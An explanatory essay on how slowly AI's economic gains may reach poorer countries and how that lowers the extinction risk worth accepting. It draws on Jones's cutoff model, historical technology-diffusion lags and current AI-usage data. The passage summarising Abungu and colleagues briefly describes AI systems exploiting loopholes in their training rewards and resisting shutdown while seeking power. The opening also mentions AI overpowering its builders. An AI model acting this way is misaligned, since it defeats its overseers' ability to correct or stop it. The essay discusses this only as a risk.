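# How Slowly AI's Benefits May Reach Poorer Countries, and What That Does to the Risk the World Should Accept

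## Why the arrival date of AI's benefits affects how much risk is acceptable

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The leading AI companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build such systems. By doing both research and routine work, these systems could make economies grow much faster than they ever have. They could also cause a catastrophe if someone used them to design a deadly virus, or if they pursued aims of their own and overpowered the people who built them. Some researchers think human extinction is possible. Welfare economics can help work out how much of this risk people should accept in exchange for the gains, and the answer depends partly on when the gains arrive and who receives them.

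*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) treats AI's catastrophic risks as global. A virus, or an AI system beyond human control, would not stop at the border of the country it came from, so a worldwide catastrophe would reach people in Malawi at about the same time as people in California. The benefits spread more slowly, because a country needs electricity, computers, trained people and firms willing to reorganise their work before a new technology raises its output. Many earlier technologies took decades to reach the poorest countries. Suppose that a frontier economy (a country that develops and first deploys the most advanced AI) starts to grow faster in the year of deployment, and a poorer country twenty years later. Both face the same risk on the day of deployment, but the poorer country waits twenty years longer for the growth.

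### The concern for poorer countries

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues set out this worry most fully in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They cover more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore, and focus on AI systems that match or beat people at economically useful tasks. They expected such systems within five to ten years. They discuss six dangers, including worse armed conflict, more durable dictatorship and mass manipulation. Two of the six bear directly on the trade-off between growth and catastrophe.

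Many poorer countries depend on cheap labour in export factories, or in call centres and computer services that firms in rich countries have moved abroad. If AI can do that work, the firms may bring it home and automate it, and may later use robots to do the same with low-skilled manual jobs. Meanwhile, the productivity gains go mainly to countries that have the models, infrastructure and skilled workers. Abungu and colleagues think some countries could become poorer relative to the rest and stay so, which is worse than receiving the gains late.

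The other danger is mass death. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to give an AI system the goals they intend. A system may find a loophole in the measure that its training rewards, and the people who grade its answers sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake. A very capable system with the wrong goals might resist shutdown, gather resources and seek power. Abungu and colleagues call mass casualties in poorer countries "particularly unjust" when the technology responsible comes from rich countries and mostly benefits them. They add that a poorer country's government could not protect its people by refusing the technology, because users can get round a national block with a VPN and the data centres may lie outside its jurisdiction. So they urge governments of poorer countries to appoint expert study groups and to form coalitions that put pressure on AI companies and Western states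 while the systems are still in development.

Others have raised parts of the same concern. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, had already asked what countries of the Global South could contribute to governing catastrophic AI risk. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a signatory of a public call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) explained that they signed because all of humanity would share the risks, while the benefits would stay in the United States, China or both. But according to *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), researchers have paid comparatively little attention to what advanced AI would do to developing countries.

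These arguments about justice and vulnerability show that the distribution of gains matters, but not how much risk a poorer country should accept. A country that benefits late may still come out ahead if the risk is small enough. Finding out whether it does requires a way to weigh a chance of extinction against a rise in income.

### The acceptable-risk cutoff

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford University economist Charles Jones imagined a planner who must decide whether to deploy an AI that would speed up growth but carry a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

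The planner compares expected welfare with and without AI. Expected welfare is the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Extinction counts as zero. If the probability of extinction is δ, deploying AI yields (1 − δ) × U(with AI), and holding back yields U(without AI) for certain. The two are equal at

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

The acceptable-risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which going ahead with AI still raises expected welfare. For example, if life would be worth 95 without AI and 100 with it, the cutoff is 5%, because AI contributes 5% of the welfare at stake.

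To calculate the two U's, Jones needs to know how much a person's welfare rises with consumption, and how much it is worth to be alive at all. He uses a standard formula for welfare in a given year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, with today's level set to 1. The curvature γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, and it must be large enough to match the value people seem to place on their lives.

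Evidence for that comes from the value of a life-year (v), what a year of life is worth to a person, measured in years of their own consumption. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year over 40 more years. Consumption per person was about $40,000 in Jones's figures, so a year of life was worth roughly six years of consumption, and he sets v = 6. This value determines ū for any chosen γ, so if γ = 2, for instance, ū must be 7.

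The remaining inputs describe the economy. Without AI, consumption per person grows at 2% a year, the American average for the past 150 years. With AI it grows at 10%, which Jones picks to give AI "the benefit of the doubt". Each year 1% of people die, with or without AI, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. He marks down future welfare by the rate of impatience ρ minus the birth rate b, and sets ρ − b at 1%. Adding the 1% mortality gives an effective discount rate (r) of 2%. For γ above 1, welfare per person alive today, added up over all future years, is then

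U = ū / r − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1) × g)]

where g is the growth rate of consumption.

At γ = 2, the first term is 7 / 0.02 = 350, which is the welfare people would have if their consumption became infinite tomorrow. The second term is how far they fall short of that ceiling. With 2% growth the shortfall is 1 / 0.04 = 25, so U(without AI) is 325. With 10% growth it is 1 / 0.12, or about 8.3, so U(with AI) is about 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325 / 341.7, or 4.9%, so a permanent fivefold increase in the growth rate justifies a risk of about one in twenty.

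The answer is very different at other values of γ. The cutoffs in the table come from Jones and assume an AI that raises consumption but does nothing for health. The welfare figures follow from his formula.

| Curvature (γ) | Welfare in a year at today's consumption | At 2 times | At 10 times | At 100 times | Ceiling | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
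| 1.01 | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 106 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.99 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

### Why curvature matters so much

The middle columns explain the cutoffs. At γ = 3, a person with today's average American consumption already has 6 of the 6.5 units of yearly welfare that any amount of money could bring. AI can add at most the last half unit, and ordinary growth at 2% would deliver much of that anyway, a few decades later. Extinction would take away all of this welfare. In his lecture slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) says that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television, but more years in which to enjoy what they have. Near γ = 1, the limit on welfare is so high that it hardly matters. A hundredfold increase in consumption makes a year of life 75% better, and a one-in-three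 chance of extinction starts to look acceptable.

Jones gets the same contrast from a simpler model, where the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The planner keeps running it as long as the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by v. At the start v is 6, so growth of 10% exceeds 6%. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them and v rises, and the planner stops when it reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and brings a cumulative risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a cumulative risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts, whatever the curvature of utility, because 2% times 6 is more than 10%.

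The finding that acceptable risk depends on the curvature of utility seems solid. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, built a separate model of an AI takeover and set the zero point of welfare at a subsistence level of consumption, whereas Jones infers it from the value of a life. They too find that a planner with realistic risk aversion tolerates little extinction risk, and that the result reverses only if welfare has no ceiling. The right value of γ is much less certain. Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably covers the reasonable empirical estimates, and that range includes γ = 1, where the result reverses. Jones leans towards higher values because, at γ = 1 or below, a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain annihilation, an implication he finds unappealing.

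Some of his other choices matter too, though less. He treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's odds of dying are the same. Many people would call extinction worse, and a planner who agreed would set a lower cutoff. A life-year value below six would raise the cutoff. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which would put v at about 4.5 and, in the formula above, raise the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9% to a little over 6%.

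That later paper assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and estimates how much is worth spending to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones then allows for the possibility that safety spending may not work very well. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over a decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of them, either because the risk is tiny or because money does little to reduce it. None of these estimates counts future generations. They also depend little on AI's benefits,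 because the $10 million is what Americans' lives are already worth. The date the gains arrive therefore matters little to the case for safety spending, but far more to the cutoff, where the gains are the only reason to take the risk.

### One population, paid at once

In the cutoff calculation, Jones treats humanity as a single population with a single level of consumption, which starts to grow at 10% a year as soon as the planner deploys AI. The number of people cancels out of the formula. This suits his purpose of finding out which forces matter, and he offers the results as illustrations. But the calculation can't represent a country that shares the danger from the first day and the growth only much later.

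The formula shows where such a country would differ. The actual risk δ is the same for everyone, because the catastrophe is global. U(without AI) is unchanged as well. U(with AI) is smaller, because the country spends its years of waiting on the old 2% path, and the longer the wait, the closer U(with AI) comes to U(without AI) and the closer δ* comes to zero. At γ = 2 there is not much to lose: the whole gain from AI is 16.7 units out of 341.7. No published model appears to put this kind of lag into the calculation. (Income differences complicate the comparison, since poorer people may have more to gain from each extra dollar, as Jones himself points out.)

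Even frontier economies may have to wait for AI's benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that a chain of tasks moves only as fast as its slowest task, so growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that still depend on people. In one of his illustrative calculations, reported by the economist Timothy Taylor in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The same dependence between tasks may bring the dangers forward, because disrupting one of them, for example by hacking the financial system, can do great damage. If so, part of the delay between AI's risks and its benefits arises even in frontier economies, and poorer countries face a further wait.

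Growiec and Prettner expect a handful of political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and these people's careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk. Jones made a similar point about entrepreneurs in an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Most of the people in a position to choose are also from countries that would see the gains first. A risk just under those countries' cutoff could therefore be well above the cutoff for a country that sees the gains later, by a margin that depends on how many years later.

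## How long past technologies took to reach poorer countries

Estimates of how long earlier technologies took to spread between countries give a first idea of how far a poorer country might trail the frontier economies. Much of this work comes from the economist Diego Comin and his co-authors Bart Hobijn, Martí Mestieri and Emilie Rovito. Their best-known result is that, over the past two centuries, countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after invention. That figure can't be used directly in the risk calculation because it includes the years that rich countries took to adopt. It also leaves out how much each country used a technology after adopting it, and the gap in use between rich and poor countries has grown while the gap in adoption time has shrunk.

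### Dating a technology's arrival

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The arrival date is harder to determine, because one imported car is not enough to count as adoption. Researchers have traditionally tracked the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, as Zvi Griliches did in 1957 for hybrid corn in the American Midwest. Doing the same for the whole world would require farm and firm surveys that mostly don't exist.

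*The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, which contains national totals for about 104 technologies over 200 years, ending in 2003. It lists 161 countries, while *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) gives 166. Some series measure machines, such as the tonnage of steamships, while others measure output, such as tonnes of steel from one type of furnace, or users, such as people with internet access. A national total rises both when more people adopt a technology and when each of them uses more of it.

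*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates arrival dates for 15 of these technologies. Seven are forms of transport: steam and motor ships, passenger and freight railways, cars, trucks, and passenger and freight aviation. The others are the telegraph, telephones, cellphones, personal computers (PCs), the internet, electricity, MRI scanners and a method of making steel.

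The method relies on electricity use following a similar pattern over time in different countries. On a logarithmic scale, a country's electricity output rises steeply at first and then flattens. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) plots these curves for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya, and they look like a single curve shifted right and down by different amounts. A shift to the right means that electricity arrived later, and a shift down means that the country uses less of it relative to the size of its economy, even long after arrival.

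Comin and Hobijn turn this into an equation for each technology in each country:

log(use) = a + log(GDP) + b × t + k × [0.3 × ln(t − T) − 0.7 × ln(GDP per person)]

Here t is the calendar year and T is the year the technology arrived in a country, so the adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The GDP term accounts for larger economies using more of everything, and the GDP-per-person term accounts for higher wages making the technology's products more expensive. The parameters b and k depend only on the technology, so the only parameters that differ between countries are T and a, the height of the curve.

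The curve's bend determines the arrival date, T. The slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T), so this part of the curve climbs 10% a year ten years after arrival and 2% a year after fifty. If a country's use is still climbing fast and slowing down sharply, after allowing for its income, it must have received the technology recently. The level of use doesn't affect the estimated date, so a country with very few telephones can still count as an early adopter if its curve flattened long ago.

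They estimated b and k from American data, which they trusted most, and then held those values fixed while estimating a and T for every other country. They put the arrival of merchant ships with engines at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. The arrival dates describe each country's own fleet, and Nigerians had seen steamships long before 1959.

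### The 45-year average

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn) finds that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. A 2008 draft gives an average of 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. The average is a poor guide to individual technologies, since ships took 118 years on average and the internet took 8. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in adoption lags and differences between countries for 18%. The rest is either shared between the two or unexplained.

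Adoption lags have also fallen steadily, by 4.3 years for every decade later that a technology appeared. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began well before computers and post-war globalisation. Some countries' speed of adoption relative to others has also changed. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted pre-1950 technologies later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted newer ones about as fast as the rich countries. Latin America was faster than average before 1950 and has been slower since.

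Comin and Hobijn estimated that these lags account for about a quarter of the differences in income between countries. In their model, each year of lag leaves a country 2% poorer, because American productivity grew by 1.4% a year after the war, which raises income by 2% a year once extra investment has followed. They used each country's typical lag to predict its income gap with the United States, then compared the prediction with the actual gap for 123 countries. Among rich countries, the predicted differences were about as large as the actual ones. The predictions were less accurate for poor countries, possibly because the data are missing in just the cases where the lags were longest.

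### Years behind the United States

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States used a technology as heavily, per person, as a given country does, rather than when the technology first arrived there. For example, Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had as many PCs per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Income can be compared the same way, and China's GDP per person in 2000 matched the American level of 1894.

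A study of ten technologies in 185 countries found that many countries lagged several decades behind the United States. In 1970, the countries more than 50 years behind in electricity produced less than about 525 kilowatt-hours per person a year, the amount needed to keep a 60-watt bulb lit continuously. That same year, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Model T. But by 2000, 28 of 145 countries were ahead of the United States in cellphone use.

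Countries that lagged in one technology tended to lag in others, even decades later. Those furthest behind in electricity in 1950 were generally furthest behind in PCs in 2002. The clear exceptions were Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea.

Usage lags are easy to interpret and need no model of how technologies spread. They measure how far a country is behind the United States, a frontier economy, rather than the time since a technology was invented. But they can't distinguish a country that adopted a technology late from one that adopted it on time and used little of it. If a country's use is below anything on record for the United States, its lag is known only to be longer than the American data go back.

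### Arrival converged and use diverged

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) set out to separate late arrival from low use. They estimated both the arrival time (T) and the height of the adoption curve (a) for 25 technologies in 139 countries, including cotton spindles, tractors, fertiliser and organ transplants. They call the height the intensity of use, meaning how heavily a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to the size of its economy. They compared each country's intensity with the average of 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan.

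The average adoption lag was 42 years. It was 130 years for spindles and 110 for ships, but only 14 each for cellphones and PCs and 6 for the internet. Intensity of use in non-Western countries was estimated at 47% of the Western level, but that average seems to include Western countries, which score 100% by definition. Without them, the same data imply about 36%.

They then split the countries into two groups and fitted a trend to each. Lags fell by about 1.1% for each later year of invention in non-Western countries and by 0.8% in Western ones. Over the same period, the intensity of use in non-Western countries fell by 0.5% a year relative to the West. These trends imply the following gaps for technologies from three different years:

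| Year of invention | Western lag | Non-Western lag | Gap in arrival | Non-Western intensity (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24% |

By this estimate, poorer countries got the technologies of the 1980s only a few years after rich ones, but then used them about a quarter as much, relative to the size of their economies. The gap in use per person is wider still, because poorer countries also produce less per person.

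*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), an earlier study of about 115 technologies, reported that gaps between countries in adopting a typical technology close by 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both this and Comin and Mestieri's finding can be true, because late starters catch up while they climb the steep part of the adoption curve and other countries are on the flat part. Comin and Mestieri estimated the gap that remains once every country is on the flat part, and found that it was larger for newer technologies.

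Comin and Mestieri used these trends in arrival lags and intensity of use to explain why incomes diverged. In 1820, the average Western income was 1.9 times the non-Western one, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. They put the estimated lags and intensities into a growth model in which the two groups differed only in technology. The simulated income gap widened by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, about three quarters of the actual 3.9. Western growth started to speed up around 1830, and non-Western growth around 1870. During the nineteenth century, late arrival and low use contributed about equally to the divergence. After that, the convergence in arrival should have closed the gap. When Comin and Mestieri held relative intensity at its early level, the two groups' relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. So the low use of technologies that had already arrived explains the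 twentieth-century divergence.

The method allows for poor countries using less technology because they are poor, but it assumes that a country with twice the GDP demands twice as much of a technology. If demand rises faster than income, some of the effect of poverty would be counted as low intensity. Comin and Mestieri re-estimated everything using the relationship between demand and income in the United States, Britain and France, where demand grew 1.6 to 2 times as fast as income. The divergence in use shrank only slightly, from 0.50% to 0.44% a year. Relative intensity could also have fallen in one large drop around 1860, though a steady decline fits the data better. If it fell in one drop, there is less reason to expect the next technology to do worse than the last.

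The intensity of a technology's use also seems to depend more on the country than its arrival time does. In the 2010 paper, Comin and Mestieri attributed 43% of the variation in intensity to differences between countries, while Comin and Hobijn attributed 18% of the variation in adoption lags to those differences. A country's record with older technologies is therefore a better guide to how much it will use the next one than to when it will get it.

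### The estimates with newer technologies

The data behind all these estimates stop in 2003. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks (2G, 3G and 4G), with figures up to 2023. For 31 technologies in 139 countries, they found an average lag of 41 years and an intensity in developing economies of 53% of the level in advanced ones. The 53% has the same problem as the 47%, and when they separated the two groups, the figure for developing economies was 44%.

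Fink and colleagues also found an apparent reversal. For technologies invented before 1990, relative intensity in developing economies fell with each later year of invention. For mobile networks it rose, to 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G and 135% for 4G. They read this as a sign that digital technologies may narrow the historical gap. The evidence is weak, because the network data measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For cellphones and the internet, where the data measure users, the average intensity across all countries in their estimates is only about 43%. Poorer countries have built mobile networks quickly, but the figures don't show that people there use them as much as people in rich countries do.

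The studies' averages of 47, 45, 42 and 41 years all come from much the same data and the same kind of equation. Any faults in the data or the equation would affect all four averages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

### From invention to the frontier

The risk calculation needs to know how much later than the frontier a poorer country's growth speeds up. The frontier-relative lag, D, is the number of years by which a country trails the leading economies:

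D = (adoption lag of the country) − (adoption lag of the frontier economies)

An average lag of 45 years from invention overstates D because rich countries also take time to adopt new technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States took about 25 years to adopt engine-powered ships, 20 years to adopt electricity and 15 to adopt cars. Subtracting the US lag from Nigeria's 171-year lag in ships gives a D of 146 years. The clearest example is electric cars, for which Fink and colleagues find an average adoption lag of 37 years, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The earliest tenth of countries adopted them within 36 years and the slowest tenth took 38 or more. All 21 countries in the estimate therefore shared nearly the whole lag, and D was about two years.

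The same subtraction works for the other technologies. The table uses the 2008 draft, which gives the lag for a country that adopted earlier than nine tenths of the others (the 10th percentile) and for one that adopted later than nine tenths of them (the 90th percentile). The difference between the two lags is a rough D for a slow country. The last column instead compares the average for sub-Saharan African countries with the United States.

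| Technology | Average lag from invention | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Difference (D) | Sub-Saharan Africa minus United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 118 years | 56 | 179 | 123 | 117 |
| Passenger railways | 101 years | 65 | 126 | 61 | 64 |
| Telephones | 54 years | 8 | 100 | 92 | 66 |
| Electricity | 57 years | 25 | 74 | 49 | 49 |
| Cars | 46 years | 19 | 67 | 48 | 33 |
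| Cellphones | 15 years | 10 | 19 | 9 | 7 |
| PCs | 14 years | 10 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Internet | 8 years | 5 | 11 | 6 | 4 |

The two methods mostly agree. D was between about 30 and 120 years for the older technologies and under ten years for the three digital ones. The subtraction has to be done separately for each technology, because the 92-year gap between the 10th percentile (9 years) and the 90th (101 years) across all 15 technologies mainly reflects the difference between ships and the internet.

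Measuring from the frontier also means that D doesn't depend on the invention date, which can be arbitrary, as with the electric car. Moving the date shifts every country's lag by the same amount.

### How reliable the lags are

Comin and Hobijn got usable estimates for only 836 of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology they tried. They dropped most of the rest because the estimated arrival came more than ten years before the invention. Some of these series were too noisy to show a bend, some bent the wrong way, as in African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war, and some started too late to include the steep part of the curve. Comin and Mestieri could use 65% of their pairs, and Fink and colleagues 57%. For 2G, only 23 of 110 countries had usable estimates. The countries that drop out are unlikely to be random, and if they are mostly poor ones with troubled histories,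 the true spread is wider than the table suggests.

Random errors in the remaining estimates have the opposite effect, because they push some countries to the extremes and exaggerate the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Even among the usable telephone estimates, the earliest arrivals are dated seven years before Alexander Graham Bell's invention. Such errors matter little when D is 90 years but a great deal when it is six.

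The method assumes that the curve has the same shape in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let the shape vary by country, they couldn't reject the common shape in 94% of cases. That supports the method, although a test on a short, noisy series would rarely reject a common shape even if it were wrong. War can also make the curve fit badly, as it did for Japan's merchant fleet, most of which was destroyed in the Second World War.

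The short lags for digital technologies are weaker evidence because the data couldn't have shown much longer ones. Comin and Hobijn kept only series with more than ten yearly observations, and their data end in 2003, so their internet estimates leave out countries that came online after about 1993. The longest internet lag they could have found was therefore about ten or eleven years, and the 99th percentile in their results is 11. The longest possible lag for cellphones and PCs was about 20 years, and the 99th percentiles are 20 and 19. The internet results cover only 60 countries, three of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

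This probably exaggerates the recent fall in D, but it can't explain all of it. Lags were already falling among technologies invented before 1950, where the ceiling was much further away. Fink and colleagues, using data to 2023, found that nine tenths of the countries with usable estimates had 4G networks within four years of the first launch. Still, the internet's D of six years is best read as the delay among countries that got it fairly early.

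Both studies also cover major technologies with long records in many countries, which leaves out any that never spread far. Comin and Mestieri treat their 25 as representative of everything invented in two centuries, which is a large assumption. CHAT has 44 healthcare technologies, but many of those series come from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, so it is a poor guide to how long drugs and vaccines take to reach poorer countries.

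### Late curves and curves that never fill in

The PC is a good test of these measures because it reached poorer countries early but they used it little. Comin and Hobijn estimate that it arrived in the United States in 1981 and in sub-Saharan Africa, on average, in 1987, so by that measure D is six years. But in the early 2000s, according to Comin and colleagues, a third of the countries in their sample still had fewer PCs per person than the United States had in 1981, the year of the first IBM PC. Their usage lag was therefore about 20 years or more. Some of these countries were probably missing from the arrival estimates for lack of data, but that can't explain the whole gap between the two measures. Even among the 62 countries where Comin and Mestieri could date the PC's arrival, a tenth used it less than a quarter as intensively as the West did.

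The same technology can be six years late measured by when it arrived and twenty years late measured by how much people use it. The risk calculation concerns income, and a few computers in a capital city do little for a country's income. The delay in arrival is therefore a lower bound on the delay that matters, especially for a technology that raises output only when many firms use it.

Usage lags are closer to what the calculation needs, but they can make a permanent shortfall look like a delay. Suppose a poorer country always uses a technology 47% as much as the frontier does, and use at the frontier grows by 2% a year. The country is then always about 38 years behind, because that is how long ago the frontier's use was at the country's current level (ln(1/0.47) / 0.02 ≈ 38). If use at the frontier grew by 10% a year, the same shortfall would be a lag of less than eight years.

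A country that adopts technologies late but eventually uses them as widely as the frontier does gets the full gain after a delay, so D describes its position well. The growth of Japan and the four East Asian economies came with this kind of catching up. A country whose use never catches up gets only part of the gain however long it waits, so it should be represented with a smaller gain as well as a delay. Comin and Mestieri's simulation has elements of both. Non-Western growth sped up about 40 years after Western growth, but by 2000 it was still only 1.5% a year, against 2% in the West.

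The historical record supports a D for AI of from about five years, if its economic gains spread like internet access, to about fifty, if they spread like electricity. The record on intensity of use suggests that many poorer countries would get less than the full gain even after D years, in which case a calculation that uses D alone would overstate how much risk they should accept.

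## How long AI's economic gains may take to reach poorer countries

The latest AI models reach most countries soon after release, so AI's adoption lag, in the sense used for older technologies such as the telephone, is very short. But the risk calculation depends on a later date, when AI starts to raise incomes in a poorer country as it does in the frontier economies. Data on who uses AI today give a rough minimum for the delay until then. Estimating the rest requires a theory of when firms automate work.

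### How far behind AI use is now

The broadest estimates come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which gives the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised records of activity on its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. It groups countries into a "Global North" and a "Global South". Microsoft updated the totals to the second quarter in September 2026, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the new figures.

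| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the North's share has stayed at just under 1.8 times the South's because use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the year.

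These shares can also be used to estimate a lag in years, like the ones Comin and colleagues calculated for electricity and PCs. The South's share has been rising by about three percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 22.9%, the North's level in the first half of 2025, some time in 2028, about three years after the North. That delay is short by historical standards, but it assumes the South keeps up its pace.

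An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts AI use below 10% in some of the least developed countries of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. The gap with richer countries widens sharply below a GDP per person of about $20,000. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text to train models on, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict.

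Lack of internet access explains about half of the gap in AI use between North and South. In the first quarter of 2026, 90.1% of people in the North were online, against 65.7% in the South. Among people online, 31% used AI in the North and 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its online population used AI at the present rate, the share of its whole population using AI would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing a little under half of the 12-point gap. This estimate is rough, partly because Microsoft uses internet access to scale its estimates of AI use, which makes the two figures correlated to some extent.

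Microsoft's measure has other weaknesses. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that countries with too little data receive a regional average, and that estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. The measure also counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who works with one all day, so it is a poor guide to where AI is changing the economy most. In early 2026 the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%, while the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, ranked 21st with 31.3%, behind Spain and Hungary.

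### What people use it for

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of samples, each of about a million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and since August 2025 has also broken the results down by country. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses five of these samples, the last from February 2026, to estimate the value of the time AI saves.

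The Index includes estimates of how long each task takes with and without AI. For example, modifying existing software takes about three and a half hours without AI and 18 minutes with it, while answering a customer's question takes 21 minutes without AI and three with it. Fan and Nguyen valued the hours saved at each country's own wages and used Claude's market share to scale up the total. Their estimate is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of the 86 countries with suitable wage data. Other assumptions about market share give estimates from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The figure is the labour cost of the time saved, and GDP would rise by that much only if people used the time to produce as much as their wages suggest.

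A second measure, the AI concentration index, bears more directly on poorer countries. It ranks a country's occupations by pay and compares how much each uses AI with how many people it employs. A score of zero means AI use isn't skewed towards either high-paid or low-paid work, and a score near 1 means nearly all of it is in the best-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Fewer than 5% of Tanzanian workers are in professional occupations, so farmers, labourers and service workers, who make up most of the workforce, get very little direct benefit so far. The pattern is similar in Uganda and Cambodia.

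The concentration is easing in some countries. The index fell in 32 of 108 between August and November 2025 and in 53 of 110 over the following three months. It was more likely to fall where English is an official language, which Fan and Nguyen attribute to English-language institutions being better represented in models' training text. Some of the decline may only reflect a change in who uses Claude. Its early users were disproportionately programmers, and as Anthropic wins a wider range of customers, its data will look less concentrated even if AI use as a whole hasn't changed.

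The Index also leaves out China, where Anthropic does not operate, and 59 of the 176 countries in the February sample had too few conversations for a breakdown by task. Fan and Nguyen used only conversations on Claude's website, not traffic from businesses that connect their own software to the model. That business traffic comes closest to automation, and about half of it is computing work, so Fan and Nguyen think their index understates the concentration.

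### Access and productive adoption

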